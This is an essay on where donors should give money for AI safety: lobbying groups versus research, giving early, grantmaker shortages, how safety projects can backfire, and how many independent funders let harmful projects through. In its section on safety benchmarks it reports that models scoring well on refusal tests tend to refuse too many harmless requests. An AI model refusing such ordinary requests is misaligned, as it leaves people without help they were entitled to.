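*Stop donating to AI safety research* takes the crowding argument seriously but concludes that donors should keep giving to AI safety by funding lobbying groups. Ordinary American charities, known as 501(c)(3) organizations, can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction and most foundations avoid them, so their funding has to come mainly from individuals. The essay compares more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which it takes to be the biggest such spender on the safety side. It also argues that research is worth more once a law requires companies to use it.

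The essay calculates how much more good lobbying must do to make up for the lost tax deduction. A donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. Since 2026, the first 0.5% of income given to charity earns no deduction, so she can't deduct the first $25,000. Deducting the other $975,000 saves her 35% of it, or $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. For the same personal cost she could give a lobbying group $658,750, so a dollar of lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to break even. This ratio is usually lower for people with less money. If the $20,000 donor earns $200,000, already itemises her deductions and pays a top rate of 24%, her gift to a charity costs her $15,440, and lobbying has to do about 1.3 times as much good.

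The funging formula shows why the argument could work. Suppose *f* is 0.8 for an established research group and 0.1 for a lobbying group, and *v* is 3 for both. A dollar to the research group then achieves 1.4 and a dollar to the lobbying group 2.8, which clears even the hurdle of 1.5. The very rich donor would still break even if *v* for the lobbying group were as low as 2.25.

But the two values of *v* are hard to estimate, and the lobbying totals are little help. The $100 million covers companies with many different aims for AI policy, while the $310,000 is a line in one group's budget. The essay's strongest example is the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". It passed the Senate as part of a defence bill and died in negotiations after Nvidia lobbied against it. That is some evidence that Nvidia's lobbying works, but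 a donor can't use it to estimate what the safety side would gain from another $20,000, particularly if companies respond by spending more themselves.

The essay counted only three policy grants among Coefficient's 158 listed AI grants for 2025, based on a search for the word "policy". A commenter named several more worth over $1 million each. The author replied that these also went to charities, which is fair, since the essay's argument was about lobbying groups. Another commenter thought the essay shouldn't have divided groups by tax status, because advocacy charities such as PauseAI are short of money too. If so, large funders' dislike of advocacy explains more of the funding gap than the law does, and a donor could support advocacy and still take the tax deduction.

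She would also have to find a group that will accept her donation. ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of extinction and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers, takes only gifts of $100,000 or more. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the Secure AI Project welcomes individual donations of any size because they would show that it has broad support. But a commenter on those recommendations complained that it was hard to tell which groups needed money most or which were effective at advocacy. Lobbying has a smaller *f*, but its *v* is harder for the donor to judge.

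### Giving before the new money arrives

If billions of dollars are coming from people at Anthropic and OpenAI, a dollar may do more good before that money arrives than after. A donor who runs a biosecurity project made this case in December 2025 with an example. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000 to give, either all now or half now and half next year. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's income by about 9% this year but only 1% next year. If value grows with the logarithm of spending, a dollar this year does nearly ten times as much good as a dollar next year.

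Groups also need time to grow, whatever their budget. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that hiring and planning take months or years, so money today is worth more than money in two years. Coefficient is spending faster partly so that more groups will be ready to use the new donors' money well. Some advocates of early giving suggest swaps, in which one donor gives to AI safety now in return for another's promise to give to the first donor's preferred cause later.

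Early grants have sometimes led to much larger projects. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund told this story while raising money for more such grants, so it naturally picked a success. Judging whether early giving is worthwhile would require knowing how all the other early grants turned out and how much of Resolution's $160 million was due to Timaeus.

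The example also assumes that next year's $10 million arrives. In 2022, people left their jobs to start safety projects because the FTX Future Fund seemed to have plenty of money. Months later the money was gone, and more people were competing for the funding that remained. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded and FTX was a fraud, but the founders' gifts could still come late or go to other causes. A donor who wants to give early can limit the loss if that happens by paying for work that is useful without further funding, such as a study that can be finished, rather than a new office.

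The main objection to giving early is that the field is now short of people, not money. A rough estimate from March 2026 put the number of people assessing AI safety grants full-time at 30 to 60 worldwide. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient says that staff time is its main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Founders are scarce as well. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* points out that before money can help, someone has to have the idea and start the organisation, and someone else has to decide to fund it.

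Scott Alexander disagreed in a reply to Muehlhauser. With hardly any investigation, he named five groups that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, for a total of $50 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund finds such groups by hiring people like him for a month or two. Alexander argued that if this method works, Coefficient could use it too and wouldn't need to beg for grantmakers, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

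Muehlhauser answered with his four reasons for gaps, and with a distinction that I think settles most of the disagreement. Choosing among applications is fairly quick. The work he was hiring for is slower: deciding what organisation ought to exist, finding someone to found it and helping them begin. Coefficient can be desperately short of people for the second kind of work while known groups could still use more money. But two of his four reasons, the queue and the lack of time to look again at recent grantees, amount to an admission that good groups wait for money because nobody has time to read their plans. (He was recruiting, so he had some reason to stress the shortage, and Alexander has been paid to advise on the other fund's grants.)

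A small donor's money can therefore still be useful when grantmakers are scarce, but it is more useful if she also evaluates the projects she funds. The field already has a good deal of money that comes without that work, so $20,000 sent to a famous research group mostly adds to what is plentiful. If she instead finds and funds a sound project that no grantmaker has had time to read, she also does a small part of the grantmakers' work, provided that her evaluation was good enough to catch a project that would have done harm.

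## How a safety project can do harm

In 2023 a would-be donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would give it $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety was a front for making AI more capable. One of the fund's managers replied that nobody could truthfully promise that a donation would do more good than harm.

The manager agreed that speeding up AI is the most obvious way for a safety project to backfire. A project can also supply staff to the companies racing to build AI, make a dangerous product look safe, turn officials or the public against later efforts, or crowd out a better team.

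### Research that makes AI more capable

Researchers often try to make an AI system safer by making it more reliable at doing what people want. This also makes it a better product. Its developer can then sell more of it, raise more money and train a larger model sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare for the dangers.

The best-known dispute of this kind is over reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a step towards AI that follows human wishes, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

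A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT sped up AI about as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research would have. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, seeing little else that separated it from the earlier GPT-3.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) still stood behind his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Another argument in the same discussion was that others would have developed RLHF anyway. John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have developed RLHF or something equally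 good.

The two sides disagree about how much RLHF added to ChatGPT and how much sooner RLHF arrived because of safety researchers. If another team would have had it working six months later, the safety researchers are responsible for six months of extra racing, which is much less than the whole effect of ChatGPT. Neither side could measure how much sooner it arrived. The harm should also be weighed against a benefit, since a decade earlier people had no idea how to get human preferences into an AI system.

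Christiano doesn't think all RLHF research is good. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he asks that alignment research address real alignment problems, and he warns against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. If two applicants proposed the same method, one to study how it fails and the other to make a chatbot more pleasant, a donor would therefore have reason to fund only the first.

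RLHF may also be unusual. Another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund argued that nearly all the people connected with AI safety who had advanced AI had done so deliberately. GPT-3, for example, was not a by-product of safety research. The only exception the manager saw was some of the applied work on RLHF. The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps by accident.

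That guess allows a rough estimate of the side effect. If all $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026 went to research, and each dollar advanced AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on capabilities research, the effect would equal $185 million of capabilities research. Anthropic alone must pay 377 times as much for purchases and leases within a year. But an average can obscure the effect of a rare project that every AI company copies, and the critics of RLHF think RLHF was such a project.

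Better control over AI can also help people with harmful aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for finely controlling a model's behaviour may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a malicious owner can use them too. *Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about governments that want to censor what models tell people. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. *Position* cites suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and predicts that the stakes will rise as AI acts with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of how others could misuse the technique. A donor could ask applicants for the same assessment.

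### Staff, skills and money passing to AI companies

A grant that trains someone in AI safety also makes that person more useful to an AI company. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI progress. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, according to *Expert Survey* (2025). In 2025 several of its researchers left and founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work. Donors who wanted to understand AI progress better had helped build the skills and reputations of people who then set out to speed it up.

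The founders of Mechanize would not call this harm, since they expect automation to make people much richer. Even if it is harm, donors' grants are not wholly to blame for the company, because people with these skills could have learned them in a well-paid job elsewhere. Epoch's data also remain available to everyone, including people who want to slow AI down. One respondent in the *Expert Survey* had a different worry about this kind of work, that research on forecasting new capabilities might help people produce them.

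Some people funded by the Long-Term Future Fund later joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One manager thought, without much confidence, that safety jobs at these companies were good for the world, but opposed taking other jobs there. The colleague who had defended safety research thought that a shortage of grants was sending more people to Anthropic. Some people were interviewing for its capabilities teams because they wanted a secure job near AI safety and couldn't find another. If that is right, paying an independent researcher's salary for a year can keep someone from joining a capabilities team. Whether a particular grant does so depends on what the applicant would do without it, which a donor can ask them.

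Sometimes the money goes to an AI company. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and spent most of its effort on advancing AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to provide most of the benefit by letting it influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

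Critics thought OpenAI gained more from the exchange than Open Philanthropy did. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's approval as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

An anonymous answer to the forum question *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* disputes the idea that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. According to the answer, Sam Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. Once on the board, Karnofsky reportedly pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though it is hard to prove what any one board member changes.

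If OpenAI had other money available, the $30 million did little to speed it up, and whether the grant did harm depends on the effects of Open Philanthropy's approval and board seat. The approval may have helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety, which could have made the company safer, faster or both. In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask, before renewing the grant, whether OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks of AI or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was pushing it in that direction. People who accept this test still disagree about whether the grant passed it.

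### Work that makes a product look safer than it is

A company might report that its new model scores higher on a safety test, leading its customers or regulators to relax. If the score rose for reasons unrelated to safety, the people who built the test have made an accident more likely. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how often scores could mislead in this way.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

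| Safety test | What a model must do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Hold conversations that people would rate well | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid stereotypes | 28.5% |
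| Human jailbreaks | Resist prompts written to get round its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the first four safety tests in the table correlated with capability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were tied to capability in this way. A company could raise its score on those tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

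Small choices about scoring can produce the same illusion. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, because its formula rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Another measure, which leaves accuracy out, correlated at only 20.1%. Donors may contribute to the problem too. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one cause, since researchers can describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

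More recent research partly supports these findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and used 48 of the tests for most of their analysis. Scores on tests of ethics and bias correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other tests of the same thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so a more capable model can look less biased. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did measure something distinct, but models that did well on them tended to refuse too many harmless requests.

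*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The study also shows that small samples can mislead. One measure from this test had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among twenty. The correlations in *Safetywashing* might also differ for today's models.

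But a high correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't show that a project does harm. If more capable models do repeat fewer falsehoods, they are safer in that respect, and the reason not to fund the work is crowding, since companies will solve the problem without it. A misleading score does harm only when someone relies on it, and these studies measured the scores, not how regulators or customers used them. Before funding a project that promises better safety scores, a donor can ask whether the scores would also rise if a company trained a larger model.

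Real safety improvements can also backfire. A company that has made its model safer may feel free to release a more powerful one sooner, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. But cars should still have good brakes, and few people in the field think AI would be safer if nobody worked on alignment.

### Advocacy that turns people against later efforts

An official who catches one advocate exaggerating may not listen to the next. A long argument about this risk has centred on PauseAI, whose protesters call for a halt to developing the most powerful AI.

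In late 2024 a donor who had compared 28 organisations named PauseAI US, the American branch of PauseAI, as one of his top candidates for a donation. A critic who was raising money for another group on the same shortlist replied that PauseAI US did more harm than good. He wrote that PauseAI's website had once presented it as more likely than not that criminals would use AI to shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. He argued that anyone who knew about computer security would dismiss that claim, and then everything else the group told them about AI. PauseAI's global leaders corrected the page after he spoke to them.

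He also objected to PauseAI US's protest that February against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". By his account, OpenAI was helping with open-source security software and discussing how to prevent veteran suicides. Most of the protesters had come because they feared human extinction, and those he talked to felt deceived when they learned what the work was.

The donor reread the exchange and still thought the matter less serious than the critic did. He considered PauseAI US less competent than an ideal protest group, but better than most possible ones. Another supporter argued that if doing nothing would probably lead to disaster, a group would have to behave very badly before the world was better off without it. The critic answered that lying to bring about a pause makes humanity less likely to survive.

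They argued mostly about the group's conduct and had little evidence of how officials or the public had reacted to it. The critic's own group soon faced a similar objection. Two advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund rated it well, but feedback from the funding round warned that it might overwhelm the movement with newcomers who understood little about the subject.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. In a 2023 discussion among funders and applicants, one participant worried that loud, vague campaigns to slow AI down would create opposition to later and better proposals. Another asked how much later those proposals would come. A clumsy campaign now could do a lot of damage if the danger is thirty years away, but advocates have little reason to protect their credibility for the 2040s if companies are three years from building something catastrophic.

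### A weak team in a better team's place

A weak team can block a better one when there is room for only one. A parliament in a small country may hear from one AI safety group and judge the whole field by it. A researcher who treats colleagues badly can put people off an entire line of research. In the same 2023 discussion, someone gave the example of an applicant with a good idea who would carry it out so badly that nobody could try it again.

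This kind of harm is hard for outsiders to check, because grantmakers seldom name the teams they have in mind. A grantmaker who criticises an applicant in public gains nothing and may make an enemy. In a typical example, Scott Alexander described, without naming it, a lobbying group that some grantmakers came to regret funding.

Kat Woods, who set up a network for donors to AI safety projects, compared judging projects with investing in start-ups, where even successful investors miss good opportunities. On that view, the field needs many attempts, and better teams will overtake the weak ones. This is reasonable for research, where ten groups can study the same problem at once, but less so for a group that wants to be the official voice of AI safety in Brussels, since a weak team in that role could keep a better one out. That can happen only if a better team exists or is likely to form soon,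 so a donor should check whether that is the case.

### How often grantmakers see harmful proposals

Grantmakers read far more proposals than donors do, and several have said how often those proposals seem harmful. In 2023 Claire Zabel, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a "substantial fraction" of rejected applications for work on the long-term future seemed harmful in expectation, though "very far from all" did. She worried that applicants could get such a project funded by approaching enough funders, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Caleb Parikh, who ran the organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund, thought many of the projects funders were passing over either looked net-negative to those funders or had little potential.

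Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for the same organisation, partly disagreed with Parikh. He wrote that the funding bar had risen over the previous year, and he was confident that some grants now below it were worth making. The manager who had answered the would-be donor was more pessimistic, and doubted that anyone could find actions with much more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well for the long-term future. The manager also warned readers not to rely on those numbers.

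These are all impressions, since none of the four published a count, and the Long-Term Future Fund admitted that it hadn't kept good track of its own harmful grants. The statements also date from 2023, when there was far less money and the projects applying for it were different. Zabel was describing rejected applications, so a donor should expect fewer harmful projects among groups that major funders already support than among those they rejected.

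Some people distrust such warnings altogether. Two participants in the 2023 discussion thought that established funders had used them to keep decisions among a few people. One of them added that the people who warned most about harm had done the most damage to the effective altruism movement.

Marcus Abramovitch runs a cryptocurrency fund and gives away his own and other people's money through Manifund. He thinks too many effective altruists "inflate the possibilities of downside risk" and so turn down grants they should make. He gives no figures either. His complaints about AI safety projects are often about waste. He once asked whether posting one to three short videos a day was full-time work that deserved a six-figure salary.

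### When a risk of harm is worth taking

Wasteful grants and harmful ones are easy to confuse, especially after the fact. Suppose a donor considers funding a new policy group. She thinks it has a 40% chance of success, worth 10 units of good per dollar, a 30% chance of achieving nothing, and a 30% chance of doing 5 units of harm. The expected value is:

0.4 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5

This is a good grant despite the 30% chance of harm, because a large funder's last grant in the earlier examples achieved 1 unit per dollar. The group may still waste her money by achieving nothing, or do harm by annoying the officials it hoped to persuade. Even then, she made a good decision if her estimates were reasonable.

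Now suppose that failure would do 20 units of harm, perhaps because the group would be speaking for the whole field at an important hearing. The expected value falls to 4 − 6 = −2, so the grant is a bad decision even if the group gets lucky and succeeds.

With these odds, the grant breaks even when failure does about 13 units of harm. To beat an alternative worth 1 unit per dollar, the harm from failure has to be less than 10. If it is between 10 and 13, the grant does some good on average, but the donor can do more by funding the alternative.

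Rare disasters can matter more than common failures. Suppose a project has an expected value of 2.5 units, counting the chance that it fails and does 5 units of harm. If 2% of the chance that it achieves nothing is instead a chance of doing 200 units of harm, the expected value drops to −1.5. A donor therefore needs to consider both how likely the project is to go wrong and how bad the worst plausible result would be.

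The same arithmetic shows what Abramovitch is worried about. A cautious donor who refuses ten grants like the first one can expect to prevent three harmful outcomes and give up four successes. For each dollar per grant, she avoids 15 units of harm but loses 40 units of benefit. Abramovitch put $10,000 into the Manifund grants that started the research group Timaeus. One success doesn't prove that his approach is right, but a rule against any grant that might do harm would exclude many projects that begin this way.

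The pessimistic fund manager compared grants to flips of a slightly biased coin. If each grant has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, a donor who makes a single grant has a 40% chance of making things worse. A fund that makes a hundred independent grants has about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm overall. But the grants may all depend on the same belief, such as that training more safety researchers slows the AI race rather than speeding it up. If that belief alone decides whether each grant does good or harm, a fund that makes a hundred grants still has a 40% chance of making things worse.

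## Why several independent funders let more harmful projects through

An applicant turned down by one fund can apply to others, so a harmful project can find a backer even if every funder is careful and well-meaning.

Suppose ten people know about a surprise party, and each wonders whether the guest of honour would rather be warned. Nine decide to keep quiet. The tenth, who is the most convinced that the guest hates surprises, tells her and spoils the party, even though the other nine judged correctly.

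*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) covers situations in which several people can each take an action that affects all the others. It shows that if everyone cares only about the common good and acts on their own judgment, the action happens more often than it should, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

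Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared the problem to an auction. The winning bidder is the one who thought the item was worth the most, so he may well have paid too much. Similarly, a donor who is the only one willing to fund a project may well have overestimated its value.

### One yes is enough

Consider a project with a true value of −1, in whatever units the funders use for good and harm. Each funder estimates its value with some error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between −2 and 0. A funder pays if her estimate is above 0, which happens 16% of the time. If *n* funders make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them pays is:

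1 − 0.84ⁿ

The chance that at least one funder backs the project is about 58% with five funders and 82% with ten. It rises because the funder with the highest estimate now decides, even though each funder judges projects as well as before. The highest estimate of this harmful project's value is on average about +0.16 among five funders. It rises to about +1.25 among fifty, where the most optimistic funder will think the project is clearly a good grant.

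About forty people can approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If they all read the same harmful proposal and made independent errors, at least one would approve it 99.9% of the time. The real chance is lower, because only a few of them are likely to read any one proposal and people in the same field often make the same mistakes.

The example also assumes that a project needs only one funder. That is realistic for someone who wants $20,000 to write a report, but less so for an organisation with a budget of $5 million, which may need several funders.

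Very harmful projects are easy to spot in this example. Five funders would let through a project worth −3 less than 1% of the time, because at least one of them would have to overestimate its value by three standard deviations. The projects to worry about are those whose harm is large but hard to see, such as a policy group that impresses donors but annoys the officials it meets.

### The cost of making funders agree

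Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. The EA Forum entry lists some ways a group can do this: adopt a procedure for deciding together, talk before acting, or make it a norm to defer to one another.

The strictest procedure gives every funder a veto, so the most pessimistic one decides. If all five funders must agree, the project worth −1 goes ahead only about once in 10,000 times. But a project worth +1 also becomes harder to fund. Each funder judges it correctly 84% of the time, so all five approve it only 42% of the time.

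Funders who never speak to each other can do better than this by being harder to convince. To bring the harmful project's chance back to 16%, each of the five must approve it with a probability *p* that satisfies:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.16

This gives a *p* of about 3.4%. On a bell curve, 3.4% of estimates lie more than 1.83 standard deviations above the average. The average estimate here is −1, so each funder should pay only if her estimate is above 0.83. The threshold would rise to 1.12 with ten funders and 1.70 with fifty.

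| Rule for five funders | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder can pay if her estimate is above 0 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any funder can pay if her estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| Three of the five must have estimates above 0 | 3% | 97% |
| All five must have estimates above 0 | 0.01% | 42% |
| The average of their estimates must be above 0 | 1% | 99% |

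A single funder with a threshold of 0 would fund the harmful project 16% of the time and the good one 84% of the time. Five funders with the higher threshold would fund the harmful project just as often and the good one more often, because a good project gets five chances to be approved. Several funders are therefore better than one if each allows for the others. But this depends on all of them raising their thresholds. If four do and the fifth doesn't, the harmful project's chance of being funded rises from 16% to 27%.

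Averaging does best because it accounts for how strongly each funder feels, as well as which side she is on. It requires the funders to tell each other what they think.

Some grants already depend on a second donor. In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), many applicants chose to receive some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors give. The fund wanted to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on one source. Matching also requires someone outside the fund to think the project is worth supporting, though a loyal supporter who gives every year adds little as a check.

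The case for restraining independent funders depends on how many proposals are harmful. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 80 are worth +1 and 20 are worth −1. A single funder would achieve about 64 units of good. Five funders acting alone, each with a threshold of 0, would achieve 68, because the extra good projects they fund outweigh the extra harmful ones. If all five had to agree, they would achieve only 34. Five funders acting alone do worse than a single funder once more than about 27% of proposals are harmful.

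Now suppose the 20 harmful projects do three times as much harm but are no easier to recognise. The five independent funders achieve 45 units, and a single funder achieves 58. A majority vote does well at both levels of harm, with 77 units at the original level and 76 at the tripled level.

This helps address an objection in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, which notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. A rule against acting without general agreement would have stopped many people whose unpopular projects turned out well. If most unpopular projects are good and the bad ones do limited damage, letting people act alone is the better policy, as in the first case above. The argument is weaker for projects that could do lasting damage, because past successes from acting alone don't make up for one very large loss.

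### What a refusal tells the next donor

A donor who hears about a project late may be choosing from projects that earlier funders left unfunded. Used-car buyers face the same problem, called adverse selection, because owners are keener to sell cars that break down.

A refusal on its own is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are harmful, and a fund declines all 20 of them and 70% of the other 80, or 56. Then 20 of the 76 declined proposals are harmful, so learning that the fund declined a proposal raises the next donor's estimate of the chance of harm only from 20% to 26%.

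A refusal from a generous fund would worry her more. If the fund declined only 20% of the harmless proposals, 56% of the projects it refused would be harmful. If three funds like the first one independently decline a project, the chance that it is harmful also rises, to 42%. But funds often refuse for the same reason, one unrelated to harm, such as a rule against supporting individuals. The second and third refusals then add little evidence that the project is harmful.

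An explicit warning is much stronger evidence. Suppose the first fund warns other donors about half of the harmful proposals and, by mistake, about 2% of the rest. A proposal that comes with a warning then has an 86% chance of being harmful. A declined proposal without one has a 16% chance, which is lower than the 20% the donor started with. The absence of a warning is therefore somewhat reassuring if the fund is known to give them, but uninformative if it never does.

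In 2023, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund published disguised examples of applications that his fund or a similar one had rejected. Other funders later funded many of these projects. One academic proposed a promising line of research on existential risks and claimed it was new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common there. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier research grant and never explained why. A third wanted to work in a sensitive area, and a different funder reported serious doubts about the project leader's competence. In other cases, the fund looked into rumours and found problems such as plagiarism or faked data.

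A donor with two free weekends would be unlikely to find any of this in the applications. Some donors told a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would do so, and they could do it faster. They had not asked the fund, which in several cases had already rejected the project.

The grantmaker had picked these examples partly because they involved possible harm. When the fund refused an application, it was usually because it didn't expect the results to justify the cost. He also gave an example of too much caution. He was looking into some minor concerns about an applicant when he learned that another funder had already given them a grant. As far as he could tell later, none of the concerns had come true.

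Adverse selection also depends on how the donor heard about the project. If it is well known among AI safety funders, the large ones have probably seen it and may have turned it down. But if a friend tells her about a student who has never applied for a grant, she knows that no funder has rejected the student's application.

A grantmaker at Manifund doubted the problem deserved much effort. He compared funding to investing in early-stage start-ups, where one enormous success pays for many failures. Suppose that of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them does a net 600 units of good, and a cautious funder might reject the one that does good. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does a net 1,000 units of harm. He believed the first case was closer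 to the truth. Another commenter replied that a start-up investor can lose only what he put in, whereas a bad grant can hurt people who had no part in it.

Checking with other funders also takes time. Manifund's staff had consulted other funders on two of the first twenty or so grants made through Manifund. At that time, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information fairly regularly for about a year, but data protection rules kept them from doing so for most applications.

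Some people objected to these private exchanges. One commenter argued that if a criticism is too trivial or too unkind to publish, funders shouldn't share it privately either, where the applicant can't answer it. The commenter also thought funders should keep their subjective judgments about a proposal to themselves. The fund's grantmaker partly agreed. He would not tell another funder that an application had fallen below his bar, but he would pass on information the other funder couldn't easily get, such as the quality of unpublished earlier work or a specialist's opinion that the research was not new.

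That is a good rule, because funders who copy each other's verdicts lose the benefit of having several opinions. If four funders repeat what the first one decided, all five do no better than that one funder, and a good project still has a 16% chance of getting nothing. Funders who share what they know and then decide for themselves come closer to averaging their opinions.

### The 2023 dispute over a network of fifty funders

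In 2023, Kat Woods announced her network, which let applicants send one application to more than fifty funders. To encourage people who had been turned down, she wrote that even the best funders make mistakes, and that one might have been hungry when reading their application. She said applicants should expect many refusals but needed only a few funders to say yes.

This advice works as well for someone with a harmful project as for someone with a good one. With fifty independent funders and a threshold of 0, the project worth −1 would find a backer more than 99.9% of the time. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy made this objection in her reply to Woods.

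Woods answered that these donors were giving money anyway. Her network would at least give them more projects to choose from and, she hoped, a place to share their concerns. She also thought small funders might notice dangers that the large ones had missed. She doubted that anyone could be sure enough of a project's harm to stop others from considering it. She wrote that if you asked 100 informed people with the same values, it would be rare for more than half to call a project net-negative.

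In the example above, 84 of 100 funders would judge the project with a value of −1 to be harmful. If Woods was right about the votes, then either clearly harmful projects are rare or informed people tend to miss the same dangers. She had no survey to show which is true, and the answer matters a lot for a network like hers.

Others objected to giving the established funders more control. One participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI and had strong ties to Anthropic, and thought it dangerous for such a funder to dominate AI grants. He wanted donors to be told about the risks and then trusted to decide. When one organisation screens every proposal, any mistake it makes about AI companies affects the whole field, even if it is entirely honest.

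Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, argued for more central screening, though he said he was playing devil's advocate. He feared that entrepreneurs would bring their usual appetite for risk into the field and fund projects too freely. He expected Open Philanthropy and similar funders to catch more of the very harmful projects than an open network would, and he preferred false alarms to missed dangers. He admitted that he might think this because he had a low opinion of how entrepreneurs handle risk. He also worried that many small, weak projects could together do damage without any of them attracting criticism.

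The participants discussed several ways to stop more harmful projects while keeping the variety of funders. The simplest was Woods's suggestion that funders share their comments. But the most useful comments are often about a person, for example that the idea is good but the applicant is untrustworthy. The more funders can read such a comment, the more likely it is to get back to the applicant.

Funders also often don't know whether a project they rejected is harmful, because grantmakers usually stop reading once it is clear that an application won't reach the funding bar. To warn others responsibly, they would have to keep investigating a project they had already rejected, then write down reasons they could defend. It is much easier to be confident that a quarter of all applications would do harm than to identify which ones.

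Kidd suggested a query service, in which a trusted third party would keep a record of rejected proposals and, on request, put cautious funders in touch with whoever had turned one down. This would avoid advertising every proposal to risk-tolerant people. But it would help only funders who asked, and donors who are overconfident about a project are the least likely to ask.

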